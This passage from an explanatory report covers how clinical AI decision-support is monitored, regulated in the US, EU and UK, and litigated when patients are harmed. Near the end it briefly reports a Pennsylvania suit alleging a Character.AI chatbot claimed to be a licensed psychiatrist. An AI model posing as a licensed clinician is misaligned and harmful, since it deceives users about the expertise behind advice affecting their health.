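The surveys also overstate how many tools hospitals check. ASTP found that fewer hospitals had done these evaluations for all or most of their models. A hospital that checks one of its 20 models would count as evaluating its AI, and a hospital that checked a model only once, a month after launch, might count too. The surveys therefore give little idea of how many hospitals would notice a fall in sensitivity within three weeks, or at all.

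### Approval for planned updates

A developer that discovers drift may want to retrain its model, but the FDA's approval system is designed for devices that stay largely the same. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that changes to a device have generally required a new submission to the agency. In 2022, Congress allowed developers to get changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make and how they will test them.

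The FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note that a plan covers only the changes it specifies, and only if the developer makes them as authorised. Other changes may need a new submission.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, was updated under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients whose data the developer had not used for training, and that the developer had to check that it performed no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients.

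An update that meets these sensible conditions can still cause trouble at a particular hospital. For example, the new version may give every patient a higher score, so that the old threshold produces twice as many alerts. The hospital would do well to run each new version in silent mode beside the old one and set a new baseline before switching.

A hospital needs to know that an update to its software is coming. Dabek and colleagues examined predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in FDA databases. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 74% of the plans described how the developer would notify users. Among devices with such a description, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, while 30% used direct correspondence. A hospital could easily miss a change to the instructions if staff don't reread them after the software is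 installed.

Only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and say that the barriers to using plans have not been identified. Without a plan, a developer has less freedom to correct a device quickly when patients or treatments change. The device is not necessarily unsafe, though, since a model that never changes avoids the risk of a faulty update.

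### The FDA's questions about real-world performance

Advance approval covers changes the developer makes, but most drift comes from changes at the hospital. On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked for views on how to measure this drift (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). The FDA wrote that developers and others evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked which measures hospitals and developers use, what triggers a closer look, and how they respond when performance falls. It stressed that the request did not propose new policy.

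The sequel, on August 18, 2026, was a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI, such as language-model assistants. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes several ways to monitor them:

- repeating benchmark tests at intervals
- having clinicians review a sample of outputs
- watching for signs of drift or declining performance

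The paper also raises the question of how developers should detect changes to a language model that another company supplies. An assistant's answers can change overnight even if its developer has changed none of its own software.

The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. This could bring useful tools to patients sooner, and no test before launch can cover everything a doctor might ask. But the approach depends on monitoring that finds problems quickly. If 1% of an assistant's answers contain a severe error and the rate doubles to 2%, clinicians would have to review roughly 800 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At ten minutes each, that would take more than 130 hours. Repeating a benchmark takes less time, but it can only detect changes in the software, because the test patients stay the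 same.

The paper leaves open how to divide the work between developers, hospitals and others. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper does not address whether the agency already has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has separately ordered the FDA to report whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices after launch.

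Schabacker said in November that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use, and that ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part. Health Data Management reports that he gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals. A shared method could make it easier to pool data across hospitals, which would be most useful for small hospitals and small groups of patients.

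### What device reports and recalls leave out

The older way to find faulty devices is to wait for reports of harm. US developers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions that may involve their devices, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. The FDA publishes these reports. In a recall, the developer corrects or removes a faulty product, which for software often means sending out an update.

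Reports and recalls work best for faults that someone can recognise in a single case, such as software attaching one patient's result to another patient's record. They can also alert other hospitals that use the same product.

Incident reports are much less useful for missed cases. In the invented hospital, the sepsis model misses about 650 patients a year even when it works exactly as its developer described. If its sensitivity fell to 50%, it would miss about 200 more. Doctors would have no particular reason to report these additional cases, because they would look the same as the other 650, with a patient developing sepsis and no alert appearing.

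The reports also cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because they do not record how often hospitals used the software without a problem. If one product has ten reports and another has none, the first may just have more users, or more careful ones. A lack of recalls is similarly weak evidence of safety if nobody has been checking. These duties apply only to software that legally counts as a medical device, which excludes some decision-support systems.

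### Reporting AI errors to ECRI

ECRI has run a free, confidential service for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972. On August 25, 2026, it extended the service to errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI, according to ECRI (2026). Its experts investigate each report and tell the person who sent it what they found. If they identify a wider danger, ECRI sends manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators a hazard report with advice on reducing the risk.

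The service fills some of the gaps in the FDA's system by accepting reports about AI tools as well as AI-enabled devices, and about errors caught before they reached a patient. These near misses can be as informative as injuries, because a tenfold error in a recommended dose is the same fault whether a nurse notices it or gives the drug. In 2024, *Toward a responsible future* recommended national safety monitoring and reporting for AI decision support, but ECRI says there is still no central system that tracks how often healthcare AI is wrong or how often its errors reach patients.

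ECRI's network will not provide that count either, because reporting is voluntary. Complicated reporting systems and fear of blame already lead staff to report too few safety problems (TechTarget, 2026). With AI, staff may not know there is anything to report, as the uncertain answers to ECRI's own survey suggest. A button beside each alert could send the score, the inputs and the software version from the hospital's log, which would make reports quicker to file and more useful. Staff would still have to notice the error, and the button would not help with missed cases, because they produce no alert.

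## Which systems regulators check before use

Regulators also check some systems before hospitals can use them, because reports of harm come too late to help the patients who were harmed. In the US, the FDA can do this only if the software legally counts as a medical device. If it doesn't, the developer can sell it without showing the agency any evidence that it works.

### The US exemption

In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation. The statute, published by govinfo, the US government's document service, sets four conditions, and software must meet all of them:

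- **Signals:** It does not process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals or patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- **Information:** It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
- **Advice:** It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
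- **Review:** It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

These conditions concern what the developer intends the software to do, and none sets a minimum accuracy. The statute doesn't require developers to apply for the exemption, so each developer first decides for itself whether its product qualifies.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

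*Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026) explains how the agency interprets the conditions. The guidance is not binding, but it shows developers which products the agency intends to regulate. The FDA issued it on January 6, 2026, to replace a 2022 version, and reissued it with a small correction on January 29.

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. The law firm Covington points out that developers therefore seemed to need a list even when only one option made clinical sense. The FDA still considers that a single answer fails the advice condition, but it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other three conditions.

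Such software is still a device, though the FDA has chosen not to regulate it, so Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* is not quite right to call it non-device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency can reverse that decision. The guidance doesn't define "clinically appropriate", and one of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic, although several would work for many infections.

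The FDA has also relaxed its position on risk predictions. In 2022, it said that any risk score for a specific disease failed the advice condition. The new guidance drops that statement and gives examples of what the agency will and won't regulate. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, set them out in groups, including these:

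| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA will regulate |
|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same prediction for the next 24 hours |
| Risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death during an operation or hospital stay, based on near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |
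| Choice of care for chronic low back pain | Choice of care for acute back pain after an injury |

The FDA's examples leave a gap between 24 hours and 90 days, and a score for readmission within 30 days falls in that gap. Staff planning a discharge usually have time to think, which suggests the FDA would not class the score as a device. But it does class software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings such as heart rate as a device, partly because the software supports time-critical decisions.

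The guidance now deals with urgency mainly under the review condition, on the reasoning that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the advice. This move matters for the FDA's new leniency, although Gonzalez and Newberger think it changes nothing because software for urgent decisions already counted as a device. The FDA overlooks only a failure of the advice condition, so software that gives a single answer in an emergency still fails the review condition and remains regulated.

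### Four examples

| | Signals | Information | Advice | Review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Meets | Meets | Fails | Fails | Device |
| Stroke-scan flag | Fails | Fails | Fails if it gives a diagnosis | Probably fails | Device |
| Ranked drug list with reasons | Meets | Meets | Meets | Depends on the reasons shown | Exempt if the reasons are adequate |
| Language-model assistant | Depends on the input | Depends on the sources | Depends on the answer | Depends on urgency and the reasons shown | Unclear |

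A sepsis alert might use laboratory results and the vital signs that nurses record on their rounds. The FDA generally doesn't treat such occasional readings as a "pattern", so the software meets the signals condition, and the readings count as medical information. But the software fails the advice condition because a sepsis alarm is a specific diagnostic output, and the review condition because sepsis needs urgent treatment. Showing the reasons for the alert would not make it exempt. Software that looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart rate readings fails the signals condition too, because the FDA considers hourly readings a pattern.

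Software that flags possible strokes on scans analyses a medical image, so it fails the signals condition no matter how clearly its output is explained. If the software instead used the radiologist's written findings to recommend whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre, the FDA would still regulate it, because its advice is specific and urgent.

Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the guidance, gives the example of software that ranks approved cancer drugs by their results in clinical studies. This software meets all four conditions because it explains how it chose the studies, identifies their full reports and shows which ones best match the patient. It also displays the drugs' warnings. A similar tool for depression fails the review condition because it doesn't provide the full reports or show which studies match the patient.

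To be exempt from US regulation as a device, a tool like PETRUSHKA, which ranks antidepressants, would need to show doctors enough about how it reached its ranking. Its trial result alone would not exempt it. The learned rule for starting vasopressin in septic shock would count as a device however clear its reasons were, because doctors have to make that decision within the hour.

The guidance has no example of a language-model chatbot for clinicians, and Covington is right that it leaves open how regulators would treat one. It does list "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a developer might need to describe, although Covington, Gonzalez and Newberger all write that it doesn't mention AI.

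If a doctor asks an assistant about long-term treatment for high blood pressure and it lists several options with the relevant guideline passages, it might meet all four conditions. It fails the signals condition if she asks it to interpret the electrical trace from a heart monitor, and the review condition if she asks what to change for the man with pneumonia whose blood pressure is falling.

The same product could therefore be exempt when it answers one question and count as a device when it answers the next. The developer could state that the assistant is not intended for emergencies, but a doctor could still ask it about one. An assistant that advises patients directly, such as ChatGPT Health, cannot use this exemption, though the FDA has other policies under which it does not regulate some consumer software.

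### Will clinicians review the reasons?

The review condition assumes that a clinician who can check the basis of a recommendation will not rely on it too heavily. But the law only requires the software to make this check possible. The FDA recommends a plain-language description of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient, including any missing inputs.

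Clinicians may make little use of such descriptions. ONC is abolishing its source attributes, which contain much of the same information, partly because it had no public evidence that anyone used them. Clinicians are probably more likely to read reasons displayed beside a recommendation than a background document. But in several experiments, clinicians accepted wrong advice that came with explanations or citations.

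Checking every recommendation is also impractical. If a doctor sees 20 patients a day, gets two recommendations for each, and needs three minutes to review the basis of each recommendation, reviewing them all would take two hours. She will probably check only those that look odd, which is a sensible use of her time but misses errors that look normal. Reviewing the basis of a recommendation also won't reveal a step that the recommendation leaves out.

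The FDA accepts that people rely too much on automated advice and argues that urgency makes this worse. Cooley objects that the agency's only cited support is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. That is a fair criticism of the citation, but newer medical experiments support the concern. The radiologists and dermatology doctors who followed wrong advice were not treating emergencies, so the FDA may underestimate the risk in decisions that aren't urgent.

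The guidance says developers may need usability tests to check whether their software meets the review condition. A good test would give clinicians some wrong recommendations, with the usual reasons displayed, and count how many they correct. This would measure whether clinicians catch errors, not just whether they can find and understand the explanation.

### Is the lighter approach justified?

The main argument for the exemption is that doctors already get advice from textbooks, guidelines and colleagues without FDA approval. Doctors are trained to judge advice and know things about the patient that the software doesn't. Requiring clearance for every tool would delay useful ones and favour large companies that can afford the process. According to Covington, critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it added conditions not in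 the law and held back innovation. Requiring a list of options could also have made advice worse, if developers had to add poorer alternatives to a correct answer.

Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software. But they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, since risk scores and suggested diagnoses can harm patients if nobody has validated them properly. They also point out that the agency made these changes without first asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

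The FDA can bring exempt decision-support software back under the device rules if it finds that using the software would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health. It must publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comments before issuing a final order. But developers of exempt software don't have the reporting duties that apply to devices, so the agency may never receive the evidence it needs to make that finding.

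The FDA's lenient policy is much easier to defend for advice that a clinician can compare with something she knows, such as a guideline, than for risk scores. If a score puts a patient's risk of a heart attack at 12%, a doctor can check the blood pressure and smoking history, but she cannot tell from them whether the true risk is 6%. Checking that requires the outcomes of many patients. The FDA could keep the policy for risk scores but limit it to developers that publish a validation study on patients from other hospitals.

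### The European Union

EU device law does not exempt software on the grounds that a clinician can review the basis for its recommendations. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. For all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the developer's compliance before the product goes on sale. Software that gives clinicians a ranked list of cancer drugs can avoid FDA review in the US, but would therefore probably need an outside assessment in the EU.

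The AI Act adds a second set of duties. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that an AI system is high-risk if it is both a medical device (or a safety component of one) and subject to outside assessment under device law. Most AI-based decision support meets both conditions, so its developers will have to meet requirements on data quality, risk management, accuracy and human oversight, as well as the logging duties.

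#### Why emergency triage has its own entry

Annex III of the AI Act lists uses that are high-risk in their own right. One entry covers systems that triage emergency patients, assess emergency calls, or decide where to send ambulances, police and firefighters first. According to the Act's preamble, these systems are included because they make decisions in situations critical to people's lives and health. The entry makes it harder for a developer to avoid the rules by arguing that its triage tool only organises a queue and is not a medical device.

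#### Human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

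These duties go further than the US review condition because a nurse needs the authority to reject advice as well as the information to judge it. But knowing about automation bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a hospital could have trained staff and a working override button and still let most wrong recommendations through.

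#### How the Omnibus treats medical devices

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, delays the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and changes some of them. Parliament had proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most requirements would apply only through each sector's own laws. The final text makes that change for machinery but not for medical devices. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) expresses the disappointment of the industry, which had wanted developers to meet the AI requirements through device law alone.

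Developers of medical devices will have to comply with both the AI Act and medical device law. By August 2, 2027, the European Commission has to specify which AI Act duties can be limited because device law already gives equal or better protection. These can include the design requirements for human oversight and logging, but not the hospital's duty under Article 26 to assign competent people to oversight.

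A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical devices and limit how far the AI Act applies to them.

The Omnibus sets these dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III, including emergency triage |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for medical devices that need an outside assessment |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

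A triage tool that is also a medical device fits the first two rows. Under the Omnibus, the tool's developer should follow the assessment procedure in device law. The Omnibus sets no separate date for such tools, so a cautious developer would prepare for December 2027.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly. This exemption does not cover systems intended for public authorities. Developers can keep selling new copies of exempt systems, so a sepsis model first sold in July 2028 could still be on sale in 2035 without meeting these duties, though device law would continue to apply. The exemption avoids disrupting hospitals that depend on existing products, but it also gives developers a reason to delay major improvements to ageing models.

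### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software with a medical purpose as a device. In Great Britain, it applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU directives and put much decision-support software in class I, the lowest-risk class. Developers can generally declare their own compliance for class I products and register them. A risk score might need an outside assessment in France but not in England. The MHRA has proposed moving more software into higher classes, which would close much of this gap. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

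In September 2025, the MHRA launched a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on a new framework, with recommendations due in 2026. The commission called for evidence on whether the current rules are adequate, how to keep patients safe as AI systems change, and how to divide responsibility between developers, healthcare organisations and clinicians.

### What clearance leaves to the hospital

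Most AI devices reach the US market through a process called 510(k) clearance. The developer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, which usually doesn't require a trial showing that patients do better. For software that reads scans, the main evidence is often a test on stored images that experts have already classified.

Such a test can make the software look more useful than it will be in practice. Suppose a developer tests the software on 300 old head scans, half of which show a bleed. The software flags 135 of the 150 scans with a bleed and 15 of the 150 without one, so sensitivity, specificity and PPV are all 90%. At a hospital where 5% of scans show a bleed, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 45 correct flags and 95 false alarms per 1,000 scans, so the PPV would be 32%.

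The test may also include too few patients from some groups. If 15 of the 150 patients with a bleed were under 40 and the software caught 13 of them, its true sensitivity for that age group could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

After a regulator clears the software, the hospital still has to test it on its own patients and decide who receives the output. It also has to find out whether staff correct the software's errors and whether patients with unflagged scans wait too long. If the software is exempt, the hospital may be the first organisation other than the developer to examine the evidence.

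## Who is liable when a patient is harmed

An injured patient can sue the clinician, the hospital, the developer or all three, but has to prove something different against each. Suppose a 54-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a fever and a fast pulse. She has sepsis, gets antibiotics five hours late and dies. The delay could have happened in two ways:

- **The doctor follows wrong advice.** The software rates her risk of sepsis as low and recommends observation. The doctor agrees and waits.
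- **The doctor overrides right advice.** The software warns of sepsis and recommends antibiotics at once. The doctor thinks the woman has flu, dismisses the warning and waits.

### The claim against the doctor

Her family would have to prove negligence, meaning that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused her death. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, explain that US and German law share this framework, and that the standard in both is increasingly what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances. In the US, a jury usually decides after hearing experts hired by each side. In Germany, the court appoints its own medical expert, whose opinion often settles the case.

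If the software advised waiting, the family has to show that a competent doctor would have treated the woman anyway. A low score alone is not a defence, because the doctor was able to examine her. The claim is strong if her blood pressure was already falling, but it probably fails if she looked like the other flu patients that night, since a careful doctor without the software might also have waited.

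A doctor who dismissed a correct warning may have acted reasonably, however bad the log looks, if they examined the woman and found good reason to doubt the warning, because about six in seven of the sepsis alerts at Tufts were false. A doctor who closed the warning without reading it has a much weaker defence. Jurors who know that the woman died may struggle to distinguish these cases. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (2016) quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on this hindsight bias: once jurors can see an abnormality on an X-ray for themselves, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it.

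### The claim against the hospital

A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, so a family that can prove its case against an employed doctor may not need to prove anything more to hold the hospital liable. But many doctors in US hospitals are self-employed or work for a separate company, and the hospital may then deny responsibility for their mistakes. The family can also claim that the hospital itself was negligent in choosing, testing or running the software, or in training its staff.

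If the software gave wrong advice, the family might find that the hospital never tested it on local patients. They would then have to show that a careful hospital would have tested it, and there is no settled standard. *Toward a responsible future* recommended validation, monitoring and user training, but these recommendations are not law. Skipping such checks becomes harder to defend as more hospitals do them. In the 2024 survey, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated its accuracy, so a lawyer could reasonably ask why this one had not.

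If the doctor dismissed a correct warning, the hospital can argue that it supplied a working tool. The family could respond that the hospital had taught its doctors to ignore the tool by exposing them to too many false alarms, or had left them no time to think. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, imagine a clinic that asks its doctors only to review the software's output and gives each of them more patients because reviewing is quicker. If an error occurs in such a clinic, whoever designed the work is partly at fault.

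### The claim against the developer

A family suing the developer would usually claim that the product was defective, either in its design or because the developer gave inadequate warnings about its limits.

A missed case does not prove a defect. If the developer said the model catches 62% of sepsis cases, the woman may be one of the 38% it was expected to miss. In many US states, the family would have to show that a reasonable, safer design was available, which requires expensive experts and access to the model. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2025) adds that it is difficult to establish what caused an error when nobody can see how the model reached its output.

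Even if the family proves a defect, the developer can argue that it warned the doctor about the model's limits and relied on her to protect the patient. Another common defence is that her failure to catch the error was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the causal link between the defect and the death.

A developer whose software correctly warned of sepsis faces little risk of liability. The family could still argue that the design made warnings too easy to dismiss, for example by giving no reasons for them, but the correct warning would weaken their case.

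### Proving that the delay caused the death

All three claims can fail on causation. Suppose 20 of 100 patients like this woman die with prompt antibiotics and 30 of 100 die after a five-hour delay. The delay causes 10 of those 30 deaths, so the probability that it caused hers is:

(30 − 20) / 30 = 33%

If a delay in treatment lowers a patient's chance of survival from 80% to 70% and she dies, the probability that the delay caused her death is about one in three, because her risk of death rose from 20% to 30%. Courts usually require a probability of more than 50%, so her family could lose even if everyone agrees that the doctor was negligent. To win on such figures alone, they would need to show that the delay more than doubled her risk of death. Some US states compensate patients for the lost chance itself, so her family might receive a tenth of the full damages there.

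This rule is a serious obstacle to claims about decision support, because the software's effect on any one patient tends to be small. If live alerts lower the risk of death by 15%, as the adjusted result of the SCREEN trial suggests, then only about 15% of the deaths that occur without alerts are due to their absence. Faulty software could therefore cause many deaths across a country without any single family being able to prove that it caused their relative's death.

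### The US position

#### Is software a product?

American product liability law developed around physical objects, and courts have often treated software as a service or as information rather than as a product. When they do, a family has to prove that the developer was careless, which is harder than proving that a product was defective. Courts in the UK and Ireland have also been reluctant to hold developers liable, according to *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2020).

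American courts may be changing their approach. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot Character.AI. The court treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. This was an early ruling about a consumer chatbot, so it is weak evidence of how a court would treat a sepsis model.

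Pennsylvania took a different approach when it sued the same company in May 2026 for practising medicine without a licence, alleging that one of its chatbots had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026). The state doesn't have to prove that the chatbot injured anyone.

FDA clearance usually doesn't protect a developer from being sued. Federal law blocks most defect claims against devices that went through the agency's strictest approval process, but it generally doesn't block claims against devices with 510(k) clearance, which most AI devices have.

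Few courts have ruled on injuries involving AI decision support, but this doesn't mean such injuries are rare. Most malpractice claims settle out of court, and lawsuits take time to follow a new technology. Berlin found that in Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuit over each technology came more than ten years after ultrasound was introduced, eight years after CT and four years after MRI.

#### Contracts that move the cost

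A developer can also use its contract with the hospital to limit what it pays. Suppose a jury awards the woman's family $2 million and assigns 40% of the blame to the developer. The hospital pays $150,000 a year for the software, and its contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees.

The family never signed the contract, so they can still sue the developer. But if they collect the whole award from the hospital, as some states allow, the hospital can recover only $150,000 of the developer's $800,000 share. Some contracts also require the hospital to reimburse the developer for patients' claims. A small hospital with little bargaining power may have to accept such terms.

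#### The anti-discrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The 2024 rule mentioned earlier applies this ban to decision tools. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* notes that the rule covers even paper flowcharts for triage, so a tool can be exempt from FDA regulation and still fall under it.

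Hospitals must identify tools that use characteristics such as race as inputs and make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. These duties took effect on May 1, 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024).

LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* (2026) reports that a federal court in Mississippi struck down part of the wider rule in October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*. The provisions it struck down had extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity, and the US health department announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce them. The ruling was about gender identity, so hospitals should assume they still have to check their tools for discrimination by race, age or disability.

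The rule would help the woman's family only if discrimination contributed to her low score. It is better suited to making hospitals fix their tools than to compensating patients.

California has passed a law, SB 503, that may catch more of these problems. From January 1, 2027, it requires developers and healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce foreseeable "biased impacts", meaning worse access, care or outcomes for protected groups (Holland & Knight, *Keeping Humans In The Loop*, 2026). Checking a tool's effects could catch bias like that of the cost-based score, which disadvantaged Black patients without using race as an input.

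### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software. A hospital that builds a model for its own use may also count as a manufacturer.

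Suppose the woman dies in Munich after her doctor followed the software's wrong advice. Her family has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her death, but not that the developer was careless. If they present enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must presume that the software was defective if any of these applies:

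- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The software breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the harm.

The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the family shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult for the family to prove. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

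These rules make it much easier to sue a developer, but they have gaps. A sepsis model has obviously malfunctioned if it reads every lactate result in the wrong units, but probably not if it gives a low score to an unusual patient. The AI Act's duties for high-risk medical devices don't apply until August 2028, so until then families will mostly have to look for breaches of device law. A developer may also have no logs left to disclose, because the AI Act requires it to keep them for only six months, while the family generally has three years to sue.

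The directive also prevents a developer from paying less compensation because someone else contributed to the harm. If the software was defective and the doctor negligently failed to notice, the family can still recover the full amount from the developer. The developer cannot exclude its liability to the family by contract.

If the doctor dismissed a correct warning, the directive offers the family very little, and they have to rely on national negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with negligence claims, partly by letting courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. The withdrawal has limited effect here because the proposal's preamble excluded harm from human decisions that merely took an AI system's advice into account, which is how most decision support is used.

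### How mock jurors judge doctors

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment in which about 2,000 US adults judged a doctor treating ovarian cancer. Software recommended either the usual dose of a chemotherapy drug or an unusual one, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every scenario. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

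Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with adults in the US and Germany in 2023, and with German physicians in 2023 and 2024. The physicians resemble the experts that German courts appoint.

| Dose the doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose, following the software | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Usual dose, against the software | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
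| Unusual dose, following the software | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, against the software | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Mock jurors in 2020 rated a doctor 1.2 points higher if she followed the software, whichever dose she gave, but only 0.7 points higher if she gave the usual dose. Following the software therefore mattered more to them than following normal practice. Among US adults in 2023, both effects were much smaller, at 0.4 and 0.3 points. None of the three later groups rated a doctor who refused an unusual recommendation clearly better or worse than one who accepted it.

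A real trial could go differently, because the participants in the 2020 experiment heard no expert witnesses and did not discuss the case with each other. The unusual dose was 4,500 mg of a chemotherapy drug instead of 900 mg, and an expert would have told a jury what five times the normal dose can do. The difference in average ratings also doesn't measure how many verdicts would change.

*Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) summarises an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They were less likely to hold the radiologist liable if the software had missed it too, and their views also shifted when they learned how often the software was wrong. A hospital defending a doctor who dismissed a warning would therefore benefit from having the software's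 false alarm rate ready.

The same team then tested whether the way a radiologist works affects jurors' verdicts. In the case in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the radiologist misses a brain bleed that the software flagged, and the patient gets a clot-dissolving drug that worsens the bleeding. Mock jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice instead of once, although the injury was the same. A hospital might therefore adopt second readings for legal protection, whether or not they catch enough errors to justify the time.

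If real jurors think the same way, the law may encourage doctors to follow software even when they have doubts. In the earlier example, 900 of the software's 1,000 recommendations were right. Clinicians followed 95% of the right ones and corrected 45% of the wrong ones, so they made 900 correct decisions. If fear of being sued led them to follow 99% of the right ones but correct only 5% of the wrong ones, they would still make 896 correct decisions, but they would catch only 5 of the software's 100 errors instead of 45.

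### State laws on clinicians' judgment

California's AB 1979, signed on September 30, 2026, applies from January 1, 2027. According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), the law requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' ability to exercise independent professional judgment when AI informs a patient's care. It also bars them from using AI to perform, on its own, clinical work that legally requires a licence. Licensing boards can take action over violations.

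The law protects clinicians' ability to exercise judgment, but it is harder to guarantee that they use it. A nurse who can override the system but has only three minutes per patient may not have time to exercise her own judgment. Boards will have to decide whether reasonable steps include giving her more time. Hospitals had objected to an earlier draft that required them to "ensure" independent judgment. The California Hospital Association argued in *AB 1979 Oppose Unless Amended Assembly Floor Alert* that this put the duty on the hospital although the clinician makes the judgment. That objection is fair for a doctor's reasoning, but not for her workload, which the hospital controls.

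Other states have passed narrower laws. Manatt Health reports that Colorado and Maine bar therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions. Utah's SB 319 requires health professionals who deny insurance approval to use their own medical judgment, according to Holland & Knight (2026), but the law doesn't cover bedside care.

#### The bill that California's governor vetoed

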